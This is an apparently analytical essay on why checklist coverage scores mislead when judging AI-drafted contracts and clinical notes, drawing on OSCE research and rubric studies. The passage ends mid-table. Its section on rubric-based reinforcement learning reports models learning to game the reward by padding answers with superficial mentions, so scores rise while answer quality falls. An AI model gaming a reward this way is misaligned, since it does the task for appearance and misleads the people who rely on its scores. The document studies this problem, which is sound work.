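In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) tested how well four inexpensive models draft contract clauses. One of their examples of faulty wording is "This Agreement shall be governed by applicable law." A scorer looking for a governing-law clause would tick the item, although the clause does not specify any country's law.

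### One serious fault against many ticks

Adding up marks makes sense when faults are separate and take about the same time to repair. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to add each missing clause, a draft missing four clauses takes twice as long to finish as a draft missing two, and the percentage is a fair summary of the work left.

Average coverage is a poor summary for a reader who needs the whole document to be right, because the same average is consistent with very different shares of complete drafts. Suppose a tool averages 96% coverage, the figure from the statement-of-work study, on a list of 20 items. If the gaps fall at random, 44% of drafts (0.96²⁰) have all 20 items. If every incomplete draft lacks exactly one item, only 20% are complete. If the gaps are all in a few drafts that lack every item, 96% are complete.

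A model's score can be much higher than its pass rate. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) counts a task as passed only if the answer meets every criterion in an expert-written rubric, and reports that the strongest model passed 40.4% of tasks. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a score of 77.4% but a pass rate of 45.9%. The score presumably gives credit for partly finished work. The choice of measure also affects the ranking. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 ties for second place on pass rate but comes fourth on score.

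Neither count allows for how serious a fault is. Narayanan and Singh tried to by grading each clause on its worst defect. Their four models (Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) drafted 22 types of clause for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. The prompts targeted 34 failure modes, which include legal invalidity, missing content and internal inconsistency. A panel of three model judges rated each clause on nine dimensions, from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or likely to end in litigation), and the highest of the nine became the clause's risk level:

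risk level = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₉)

A clause that scores 4 for legal soundness and 1 for everything else gets a 4 under this rule, although its average of 1.33 would look excellent.

Of the clauses, 23.9% were at Level 1 and 16.8% at Level 2. Another 36.3% were at Level 3, meaning ambiguous or risky, and 22.9% at Level 4, meaning problematic or possibly unenforceable. Only seven clauses reached Level 5. Consumer contracts did worst, with 27.2% of clauses at Level 4, compared with 22.0% for business contracts and 19.3% for government contracts. Average risk also varied with what the prompt was designed to test:

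| What the prompt tested | Average risk | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance and jurisdiction | 3.04 | Missing statutory safeguards, unclear governing law |
| Legal reasoning | 2.66 | Poor handling of causation, proportionality and time limits |
| Understanding of context | 2.60 | Unstable drafting when facts were incomplete or several parties were involved |
| Contract structure | 2.59 | Missing notices, exceptions and fallback remedies |
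| Accuracy and trustworthiness | 2.57 | Plausible wording based on unsupported assumptions |
| Ethics, privacy and accountability | 2.01 | Broad rights over data, incomplete privacy safeguards |

Narayanan and Singh give averages for these groups and some of their subdivisions, but not a failure rate for each of the 34 modes. The worst subdivision was legal standards, at 3.43. The models did best on formal drafting quality, coherence and fit with the scenario, and were weaker on compliance and on allocating risk between the parties. Narayanan and Singh argue that an average would therefore hide serious defects in well-written clauses. This is plausible, but they do not report how the clauses would have scored under an average, so the size of the effect is unknown.

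The risk levels warrant some caution. Each judge scored each clause, the judges ranked one another's assessments anonymously, and the top-ranked assessment became the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both a drafter and a judge. Its drafts had the largest share of high-risk clauses among the four models, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but a panel without it would have been better. The plan included manual review of about 10% of outputs, but the paper gives no results from it. The paper also gives two clause totals, 8,956 and 8,869. The percentages here use the smaller one.

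Taking the maximum also magnifies judging errors. If a judge wrongly gave a 3 on each dimension 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, 37% of flawless clauses would be rated Level 3. Some of the 59% of clauses at Levels 3 and 4 may be there because of such errors.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests more directly what happens when a rubric adds up weighted criteria. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them with such a rubric. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer that lost its key recommendation but gained one superficial mention could therefore score about six points higher.

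The researchers then grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. Padding the answer by naming an item no longer raised the score, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points.

### Additions and contradictions

An early clinical trial shows that a document can score highly and still describe things that never happened. In *ChatGPT's Ability to Assist with Clinical Documentation*, Baker, Dwyer and colleagues (2024) asked 11 medical students, trainee surgeons and surgeons to interview standardised patients, who present a scripted case. Each participant wrote up three histories, one by typing, one by dictation and one with ChatGPT.

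Reviewers rated the histories on the PDQI-9, which scores nine qualities of a clinical note from 1 to 5. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review by Bracken, Reilly and colleagues (2025), lists average totals of 35.9 for ChatGPT, 31.6 for dictation and 30.4 for typing. It cites typical scores of 36.6 for a good note and 26.2 for a bad one. ChatGPT's average was close to the typical score for a good note, yet four of its 11 histories contained invented elements.

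Accuracy is one of the nine qualities, so the worst possible mark for it lowers a note's score by four points, less than ChatGPT's average lead of 4.3 over dictation. The trial was small (the 95% confidence interval for the share of notes containing inventions was roughly 11% to 69%), the reviewers agreed poorly about quality, and the software is long out of date. The scoring problem remains, because on any scale that adds thoroughness and organisation to accuracy, a long, tidy note can earn enough points to offset a false statement.

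A presence checklist offers even less protection because it has no item for accuracy. Bracken and colleagues found nine studies that assessed the quality of AI-written clinical documents. Three detected invented or false content, three reported none, and three did not test for it. In one of the studies that did not test for it, discharge summaries by ChatGPT and by junior doctors both contained 97% of the required items. These equal scores would not mean equal quality if one set of summaries also contained invented diagnoses.

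People make things up too, so it is unreasonable to require an AI draft to be faultless. *ChatGPT-4 generates orthopedic discharge documents faster than humans maintaining comparable quality* (2024) compared the model with one surgeon on six fictional cases and concluded that the documents were of similar quality. According to Becker's Spine's *ChatGPT 10 times faster at notetaking than orthopedic surgeons*, a trade report on the study, ChatGPT's documents had four hallucinations or inaccuracies and the surgeon's had six. Six cases and one surgeon are too few to show which is safer. Still, comparing the model's errors with a person's is the right approach, and it was possible only because the researchers counted errors as well as required content.

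In a contract, the unwanted addition may be a clause that takes away what another clause grants. Narayanan and Singh describe faults such as intellectual-property clauses with contradictory rules on who owns jointly developed work, and a waiver under which a user permanently gives up all legal claims. Their models wrote one clause at a time, so the study could not test for conflicts across a finished contract. For example, clause 7 of an agreement might keep information confidential for five years, while a schedule at the back ends all obligations on termination. A scorer can tick "confidentiality" at clause 7 without reading the schedule.

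### Tools steered towards the list

Developers can guide a tool by putting the checklist in its prompt, as the statement-of-work team did. They can also try many versions of a prompt and keep the one with the highest coverage, or train the underlying model on the score.

Listing required clauses in the prompt is fine in itself, but it changes what a high score can show. If a tool includes an audit clause without being told to, that is some evidence that it can identify what such a contract needs. The same clause shows mainly that the tool followed instructions when the prompt asked for it, as may have happened with the extra clauses in the CA-RAG experiment.

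A checklist score can also rise sharply without any change to a model. In *Effect of pre-visit computer-assisted history-taking with a structured copy-ready summary*, patients answered the software's questions before seeing a doctor, and all 22 clinical notes in the intervention group contained the software's summary, copied largely word for word. Median completeness was 100% for these notes and 46.9% for the control group's. Within the control group, orthopaedists scored 10% and rheumatologists 75%, probably partly because orthopaedists had less use for questions about inflammatory rheumatic disease. The pilot is good evidence that pasting the summary gets the listed information into the record, but weak evidence that the doctors took better histories or wrote more useful notes.

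### How training on rubric scores works

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extended reinforcement learning to tasks without a single checkable answer. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model so that it produces more of whatever earns a high score, called the reward. With a rubric, one round goes like this:

1. The developers choose a prompt that has its own rubric of weighted criteria.
2. The model writes several answers to the prompt, often eight.
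3. A model judge marks each criterion as met or not met.
4. Software turns the marks into a weighted score between 0 and 1, which serves as the reward.
5. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. It then adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

When the criteria cover only whether something is present, the reward is a weighted measure of how much the answer covers. Suppose the average reward in a group is 0.5 and two answers score 0.6, one by getting the diagnosis right and the other by adding a list of general health reminders. The algorithm reinforces both equally. Reminders are easier to produce than a correct diagnosis, so over hundreds of rounds the model may learn to add them without getting better at diagnosis. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without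 doing the intended task better.

### What happens to quality during the training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions, and separated two causes of misleading scores. The judge can give credit by mistake, or the rubric can be incomplete, which can make scores misleading even if the judge applies it perfectly.

To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers had three stronger models check the criteria that, according to the judge, the model had newly begun to satisfy. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The judge made mistakes familiar from checklist scoring, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or giving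 credit for an answer that was on topic but did not make the required claim.

A better judge did not solve the second problem. The three stronger models compared medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and concision by 2.91. The graders were models rather than doctors, and the team trained only one model per setup, so the exact figures could change in a repeat. But one would expect this pattern from a rubric with 90% of its weight on presence.

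*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal with another small model, Qwen3-4B. Training raised its HealthBench rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which the researchers had kept out of the training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria. One of them was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

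Length alone does not explain the fall. Training the model to write answers 42% shorter left the score on the physician criteria at 27.1. Requiring groups of criteria to be met together, without changing their wording, raised the score to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. The other two-thirds remained, so the way marks are added up may not be the only problem. Here too, a model judge, not a physician, applied the physicians' criteria.

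A total score can also rise while the scores on some dimensions of quality fall. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into separate dimensions and found that some declined steadily as the overall score improved. They attribute this partly to rubrics with many items on one dimension and few or none on another. Reporting each dimension separately would at least show these declines.

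Other teams are adding ways to detect gaming during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge marks as unmet. It also randomly leaves out criteria during training to make gaming harder. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses a stronger model to look for "vacuous credit", meaning points that the evidence in the answer does not support.

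### When rubric training does help

Training on rubrics does not always make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two model judges that saw no rubric compared the trained and untrained models in four areas. Both preferred the trained model almost every time in creative and other writing tasks. They also preferred it in dialogue, though one did so only narrowly. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%. Such a large disagreement is a reason to distrust any single model judge, even one that works without a rubric.

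*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also checked its gains independently. Two judges from different model families rated the answers from 1 to 10, using a reference answer but not the training rubric. Ratings rose by about a tenth of a point in every comparison. This small improvement could not have come merely from repeating phrases that the training judge favored. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* reports that expert-written rubrics brought larger benefits in following instructions and carrying out multi-step tasks, and that these benefits transferred beyond the training material.

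These results are compatible with the failures in medicine. Many instruction-following tasks consist of meeting explicit constraints, so a model that satisfies more criteria does more of the task. In medical advice, a model can satisfy many criteria just by mentioning things, and the extra text can obscure an urgent recommendation. Contracts and clinical notes probably carry some of the same risk, because a clause or a symptom is easy to mention and surplus text can change the meaning or hide what matters. No one trained a contract-drafting tool in these experiments, so the size of the risk in contracts is unknown.

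Buyers can partly protect themselves by scoring drafts against criteria the developer has never seen. The researchers found the drop in the physician-criteria score only because they had held those criteria back.

### When a full checklist does mean a good document

For short standard forms with fixed wording, checking that the required items are present is enough to judge quality. Suppose a regulator prescribes a one-page notice telling customers how to cancel a contract, with blanks for the trader's name, the address and the deadline. The checklist is complete because the regulator has decided what the notice must contain. A program can compare each sentence with the official text to confirm that it is correct and to find any extra sentences. The notice is invalid if anything is missing, so there is no need to add up marks for individual items. Steering the tool towards the checklist only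 means telling it to fill in the form.

The blanks still need checking, because a notice can match the official text and give the wrong deadline. Looking up the trader's name and address is clerical work, but calculating the deadline may take some legal knowledge. Completeness alone is not enough even for purely technical forms, as the battery passport files showed.

Many working documents combine standard wording with negotiated terms. Narayanan and Singh found that their models did best with standardised, repetitive drafting patterns. These are also the easiest to check against an approved text, so a firm could have software check the standard clauses and lawyers read the negotiated ones, along with any passage where the two kinds of clause might conflict.

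## Checklists against expert ratings in clinical examinations

Medical schools have compared checklists with expert judgement for decades, though for scoring people's performances rather than documents. Much of the research concerns the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates work through a series of timed stations. They might interview an actor playing a patient at one station and stitch a wound on a model at another. Every candidate does the same tasks, and an examiner watches and scores each performance.

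Examiners score clinical examinations in two ways. On a checklist, they mark whether the candidate did each listed thing, such as asking about allergies or putting on sterile gloves. In a global rating, they give one overall judgement of quality on a scale, such as "clear fail" to "excellent pass". Medical researchers also use "global rating" for a short set of broad judgements, such as how well the candidate handles instruments. Many exams record both kinds of score for the same performance, so researchers can see where the two differ.

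### When experienced doctors score worse

The most cited comparison is *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999). In it, 14 clinical clerks (medical students working on the wards), 14 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and 14 family physicians each conducted two 15-minute psychiatric interviews. The family physicians got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

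The usual explanation is that experts take shortcuts. A student who does not recognise the problem works through every question they can remember, whereas an experienced doctor spots a likely diagnosis and asks questions that would confirm it or rule it out. On a 20-question checklist for a patient with low mood, a student who asks 17 of the questions would score 85%, even if the answers never influence what the student asks next, while a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis after 11 well-chosen ones would score 55%.

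Direct evidence for this explanation is thin. For a later study, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics of expertise* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues filmed interviews by three groups of the same sizes and classified everything the participants said. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the experts', but the groups differed significantly only in their use of summary statements, in which a doctor sums up what the patient has said. The researchers thought the recordings contained signs of expertise that were too subtle to capture by counting.

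Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, note that the main US licensing exam dropped its checklist for history-taking because it did not distinguish well between stronger and weaker candidates.

### Evidence in favour of checklists

Two psychiatric interviews are a narrow basis for a general rule. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, gathered 45 studies of simulated clinical tasks, with 1,819 trainees, that scored the same skill in both ways. They pooled three kinds of reliability, where 1 means perfect consistency:

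| Consistency | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between items on the same scale | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Raters agreed with each other about equally well whether they used checklists or overall judgements. This counts against both the claim that checklists are unreliable and the assumption that overall judgements are too subjective to repeat.

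The other two rows favour global ratings, but less clearly than they appear to. The checklist figure for consistency between items comes from only four studies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.84. A rater who forms one impression and repeats it across several scales would also produce high consistency between items. Most exams used the same global scale at every station but a new checklist for each task. Ilgen and colleagues suspect that this lowered the checklist figure for consistency between stations.

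Across 16 studies, checklist scores and global ratings had a pooled correlation of 0.76, so they shared about 58% of their variation (0.76 squared). The review also compared how well the two methods separated people at different stages of training. Twenty-five studies found no difference, seven found global ratings better and two found checklists better.

In 39 of the 45 studies, however, the same rater completed both forms, so one score could have influenced the other. Cunnington, Neville and Norman avoided this problem in *The risks of thoroughness* (1996) by splitting 96 students into two groups. Examiners used checklists for 39 students and a single global rating per station for the other 57. The two methods were equally reliable. Because each student had only one kind of score, the experiment could not show how closely the methods would agree on the same student.

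Wood and Pugh (2019), in *Are rating scales really better than checklists for measuring increasing levels of expertise?*, tested the claim about expertise on a larger scale. They analysed three annual exams, each with nine stations and between 73 and 86 internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 of the 27 stations. Ratings rose while checklist scores did not at only one station.

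The two methods performed equally partly because, at some stations, neither found a difference between training years. Ten of the 12 stations with structured oral questions showed a difference, compared with three of the 12 on physical examination and none of the three on communication. The study also included no one beyond the fourth year of residency, so it could not have detected the fall in checklist scores that Hodges and colleagues found among doctors with many years of practice. Here too, the same examiner completed both forms.

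Wood and Pugh suggest that checklists have improved since 1999. Older ones tended to list everything a candidate could do, while newer ones cover mainly the key features of a case. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe further changes at Leeds, where examiners score groups of related actions together, give partial credit and weight important items more heavily. Replacing these weights with a simple scheme changed the result for eight candidates, about 3% of the year group. Homer and colleagues estimate that it changed about 30% of decisions for candidates near the pass mark.

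In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (2013), a checklist and a global rating both distinguished levels of skill among 45 physicians performing heart ultrasound, but the checklist was more reliable. Raters scored each checklist item on a five-point scale instead of yes or no, so they judged how well the physicians did each thing as well as whether they did it.

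### High scores and serious errors

A checklist can track training well on average and still pass someone unsafe. Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists*, filmed 34 first-year residents inserting a central line, a tube that goes into a large vein, in a mannequin's neck. Two trained raters scored the films with a 10-item checklist, a 21-item checklist and a global rating scale. The raters judged 13 residents not competent, 11 of whom had scored at least 80% on the checklists.

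These 11 residents had made serious mistakes. Five had broken sterile technique, four had let go of the guidewire, which can then be lost inside a patient, and two had made more than six attempts to insert the line.

The longer checklist did include "Never let go of the guidewire" and "Maintain sterile technique". But each was worth one mark in 21, so a resident who let go of the guidewire and did everything else right would have scored 95%. Requiring full marks would have failed every incompetent resident, but also 19 of the 21 competent ones. Ma and colleagues suggest adding safety items or giving critical items more weight, but did not test either change.

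Low scores were more informative, since everyone who scored below 80% was also incompetent according to the global rating. A checklist could therefore be used to identify some residents who needed more practice, but not to confirm that the others were competent.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison treats the experts' ratings as the truth, and that the checklist could arguably be the standard instead. The raters also agreed only moderately about who was competent, with a kappa of 0.52. The specific errors are better evidence, because a contaminated needle is dangerous regardless of how the examination is scored.

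Later studies found the same pattern. In *Diagnosing Technical Competence in Six Bedside Procedures*, Walzak, Bacchus and colleagues (2015) analysed 218 filmed performances by 47 residents. High checklist scores again failed to rule out incompetence, and this time the raters agreed almost perfectly on who was competent (kappa 0.84 to 1.00 across procedures). In *Mind the Gap*, Meliagros, Garber and colleagues report that 94% of residents completed every checklist item for one common procedure, but only 79% also reached a global score of 4, the level the researchers were looking for. For another procedure, the figures were 79% and 48%.

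Some checklists omit dangerous errors. *Checklists for assessment and certification of clinical procedural skills omit essential competencies*, a review of how trainees are tested on procedures, found that many checklists left out basic precautions such as handwashing.

At one station in Pell and colleagues' exam, 26 of 230 students passed on the checklist without a clear pass from the examiner, and nine got a clear pass from the examiner but failed on the checklist. The researchers treat a lopsided split like this as a reason to investigate the station. The checklist may omit something the examiners cared about, such as unsafe practice, or the examiners may have misunderstood the task. Over four years, 15–20% of stations had a substantial mismatch between the two scores or an uneven split among borderline students.

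Clinical examinations can also use examiners' judgements to set the pass mark for a checklist. A method called borderline regression fits a line relating students' checklist scores to the overall grades examiners gave them, then sets the pass mark at the checklist score that corresponds to "borderline". A score of 65% could therefore be a pass at a difficult station and a fail at an easy one. Studies of drafting tools rarely have a comparable method, so a reader cannot tell whether 90% coverage is impressive or barely adequate for that type of document.

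### A correlation of 0.19 in emergency care

The two methods agreed much less in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014), a study of a Dutch emergency-care course. Each of 144 residents managed one of four simulated emergencies for 15 minutes. Examiners used a checklist to mark whether the resident's critical decisions were correct and timely, and rated on a ten-point scale how well the resident could work independently. The correlation between the checklist and the overall rating was 0.19. Written knowledge test scores correlated modestly with the rating (0.27) but had no statistically significant correlation with the checklist.

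The correlation of 0.19 probably exaggerates the disagreement. Average checklist scores were 92%, 93% and 96% in three cases but 40% in the fourth, which involved severe blood loss after an injury. Average global ratings hardly varied, so examiners seem to have made allowances for the harder case or thought its checklist too demanding. Pooling the cases mixes these differences between cases with differences between residents. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of roughly 0.35 among residents who had the same case, still far below the 0.76 in the review by Ilgen and colleagues. The near-perfect scores in three cases also left little room for the checklist to distinguish good residents from excellent ones.

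The same problem can arise with documents. If a study pools letters and contracts, and contracts have the longer and harder checklist, the overall correlation between coverage and quality may be a poor guide to the correlation within either type. Researchers should calculate it separately for each.

Raters also agreed less on the checklist than on the global rating. Eight of them rescored films of 22 residents, and their agreement was 0.30 on whether decisions were correct, 0.39 on whether they were timely and 0.50 on the global rating. An exam would need 13 raters to score correctness with a reliability of 0.80, but only four for the global rating.

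This is less surprising given that the checklist asked raters to judge correctness as well as record what happened. The raters came from different specialties, and in discussions afterwards they disagreed about which items were relevant. Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that global scales should generally replace checklists. One course with a single scenario per resident is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially given the much better agreement in the 45-study review.

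### What a checklist lets a novice do

If a checklist could make up for a lack of expertise, inexperienced raters should score about as reliably with it as experienced ones. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015), 12 raters watched the same films of 12 veterinary students doing tasks at four stations, including putting a halter on a cow and bandaging a horse. Six raters from Calgary had one to six years' experience scoring OSCEs, while the other six, from Edinburgh, had none.

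| | Experienced raters | Novice raters |
|---|---|---|
| Average checklist score | 77.0% | 77.4% |
| Average global rating | 67.6% | 66.9% |
| Reliability of checklist scores | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Reliability of global ratings | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Reliability here means how consistently the scores separated stronger students from weaker ones across raters and stations. Using the checklist, novices gave the same average score as experienced raters but were much less consistent about which students were better. Novice raters might be adequate for a developer who wants to know only a tool's average coverage, but relying on them to choose the best of several drafts would be riskier.

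The novices were more consistent with the global scale than with the checklist, but they may still have needed the checklist. Every rater completed it first, and going through the steps may have taught them what to look for. The experienced group had also received checklist training, so the gap between the groups may reflect training as much as experience. The novices were new only to scoring exams, so the study is indirect evidence about people with no professional background who mark AI-written text.

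### From performances to documents

Critical errors pose the same problem in documents, as in the contract with the unlawful subcontracting clause. Low scores should also be useful for documents, provided the checklist contains only things the document needs. For example, a contract missing a fifth of its mandatory clauses is not ready to sign, even if it is well written.

Dankbaar and colleagues also note that candidates' results vary more from case to case than from rater to rater. The large differences between consultations in the study by Kernberg and colleagues suggest that drafting tools' results follow the same pattern. If so, a developer with a fixed budget would usually learn more from extra briefs than from extra raters.

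Documents are easier to score in one respect, because graders can reread them. An examiner at a live station has one chance to see whether a candidate's glove touched the bed. The 22 residents in the emergency-care study averaged 93% on the checklist when examiners scored them live and 82% when other raters scored them from film, perhaps partly because a camera shows less than an examiner can see in the room. Two lawyers grading a contract have the same text and can return to any clause. A missing clause is also often a smaller problem than a missed step at the bedside, because a lawyer who notices it can correct the draft before anyone signs, whereas a doctor cannot undo a contaminated injection.

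Exam candidates do not normally see the scoring sheet, and Leeds keeps its sheets in a secure collection. A student who remembers to ask about allergies has therefore shown some knowledge of what matters. Coverage of the required sections in an AI-drafted document is weaker evidence of such knowledge when developers put those sections in the prompt, as the statement-of-work team did.

Being thorough also uses up a candidate's time. In a 15-minute interview, every unnecessary question takes the place of a useful one, and choosing between them is part of the skill. A language model can add ten clauses in seconds. Hodges and colleagues saw checklist scores fall among experienced doctors, but this is unlikely to recur among better models, because skipping items would save them little time. The more likely problem is that most tools will score close to 100%.

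The correlation of 0.76 may not hold among such tools. Ilgen and colleagues note that many studies deliberately mixed trainees at different levels, which makes differences in performance easier to spot. Two measures that agree on who is a beginner and who is an expert can still disagree about which of two experts is better. If two drafting tools each cover 95% of a checklist, a buyer has to read the drafts, or have an expert read them, to find out which tool writes the better contract.

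## Who writes the checklist and who applies it

Experts can influence an evaluation without reading every draft. A lawyer can write the checklist and leave the marking to a paralegal or a language model, or can mark drafts against a list that a software developer wrote. This gives four combinations:

| Who writes the criteria | Who applies them | What the scores can support |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | Conclusions about correctness and, if the criteria cover it, fitness for purpose |
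| Expert | Layperson or model | Conclusions about coverage of a sound list. Conclusions about correctness only if tests show that the scorer marks such items as experts do |
| Layperson or model | Expert | Conclusions about whether the listed items are correct, but not about whether the list omits something important |
| Layperson or model | Layperson or model | Comparisons between versions of a tool, on a list that no expert has checked |

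An expert who applies someone else's checklist may be unable to use much of what they know. Suppose a lawyer scores a contract against ten items that a developer chose. The lawyer can confirm that all ten clauses are lawful, but if an eleventh clause is void, the score sheet has no place to record it. Adding a blank box for other faults would be an easy fix.

Many checklists are written partly by models and partly by people. For *Xpertbench* (2026), ByteDance's benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, models drafted the criteria, practitioners rewrote them and gave each a weight from 1 to 10, and another expert reviewed the result. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) sorts published methods into five types by their starting point. In two of them, a model can work alone, deriving items from the task or from a contrast between good and bad answers. The others start from reviewers' feedback,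 from aspects of quality that experts have defined, or from sessions in which evaluators think aloud. A study that calls its checklist "expert-validated" should explain what the experts did, because the phrase could cover anything from writing every item to glancing over a finished list.

### How good are model-written checklists?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared rubrics written by people and by models. They used 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, general chat and other topics. People had already chosen the better answer in each pair, and the team kept pairs that were hard to judge, for example because the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Annotators wrote a rubric for each request, usually with four to six yes-or-no items, without seeing the answers. Seven models then tried to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric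 they had written themselves, and with the human one. These are the results for four of them:

| Model judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The seven models were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own, on a test where guessing would score 50%. Generating more rubrics per request barely helped. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly drawn human-written items, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

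One request was to calculate the savings on 120,000 over 30 years, but it gave no interest rate. An answer earned credit under the human rubric if it asked for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. The same thing could happen with a contract if the brief leaves out the notice period, because a checklist item such as "states a notice period" gives credit to a tool that invents one.

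Even with human rubrics, the best judge reached only about 85%. In some cases a judge noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because it explained things better or met more of the other items. The gap may also be a different size for professional documents, since these were general requests selected for difficulty. Human rubrics may have had some advantage because human preferences defined the right answers.

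Model-written lists can also require too much. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, studied reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. They had planted the weaknesses, so they knew that 24 of the 72 reports were correct and 48 were flawed. A report passed only if it met every item on the list. Depending on which of three Claude models was the judge, 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports passed with six hand-written items per system, while 0% to 4.2% passed with 12 generated items. With the main judge, every flawed report failed under both lists.

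Of the generated items that failed correct reports, nearly all required content outside the task. One required a recommendation to disable anonymous access, although the task was only to report weaknesses. Under the all-or-nothing rule, one such item was enough to fail a correct report. For a shorter generated list, allowing one missed item raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

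One superfluous item in a 12-item checklist would lower a correct document's coverage score by only about eight points. The item would still distort comparisons, because a tool that pads its drafts with unrequested advice would score higher than one that did only what the client asked.

The hand-written list had an unusual advantage because its author knew which weaknesses the team had planted. But in a larger set of reports, 12 omitted a real weakness that was not part of the planted scenario, and the hand-written list caught none of these omissions.

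Asking a model to improve a checklist can make it worse. After Claude Opus 5.5 had reviewed the hand-written list four times, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. Most of the items it added required reports to give advice on fixing the weaknesses. But showing the model 36 reports marked only "pass" or "fail" raised the share of correct reports that passed a generated list from 5.6% to more than 80%. The model needed outside information about what the task required, which it could not get by rereading its own work.

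### A generated list that nearly matched the experts

In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) got much better results from generated rubrics. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents can write software documentation that a project's maintainers would accept. The model that researched each rubric could browse the web, install the software and see how it behaved. A second model from a different family then challenged the proposed items, and the two exchanged evidence until they agreed or reached a set limit.

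On 23 tasks, the generated rubrics covered 220 of the 242 criteria that maintainers had approved (90.9%), missed 17 and conflicted with five. Only 216 of the 361 generated criteria (59.8%) matched something in the maintainers' rubrics, even counting partial matches. Of the 137 with no counterpart, 76 were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated, such as formatting conventions and safeguards against invented content. When Liu and colleagues scored competing drafts with both kinds of rubric, 85% of the orderings agreed.

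This is encouraging, but AI helped write the maintainers' rubrics. The maintainers commented on the drafts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the comments into criteria, and the maintainers then edited and approved the criteria. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect how models phrase and divide criteria. Only one maintainer reviewed each task, and two of the researchers work for a company that sells documentation agents.

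In *RubricBench*, the best generation method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria and the worst 26.3%. These figures are not directly comparable with 90.9% because the two studies matched criteria differently. Still, a likely reason for the gap is that Liu and colleagues' model could investigate the software, while the models in *RubricBench* worked mainly from the request. For a contract, the equivalent would be to give the model the client's instructions, the relevant statutes and some approved precedents before it writes the checklist. A lawyer could then delete the unnecessary items. This is quicker than writing a list from scratch, but maintainers still needed 30 minutes to an hour for each rubric when a model did the drafting.

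Checklist items written by people are not always useful either. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists did not always improve model judges' evaluations, and that items with a negative effect often overlapped with human-written ones. In *DOGBENCH*, after maintainers finished their own rubrics, they often agreed with generated criteria they had not thought of.

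### Which items a non-expert can mark

Whether a layperson can apply a checklist depends on the information each item requires. Here are four possible items for an employment contract:

| Item | What the scorer needs |
|---|---|
| Is there a termination clause? | The contract |
| Is the notice period the one the client asked for? | The contract and the client's instructions |
| Is the notice period at least the legal minimum? | The contract, the employee's details and the current legal minimum |
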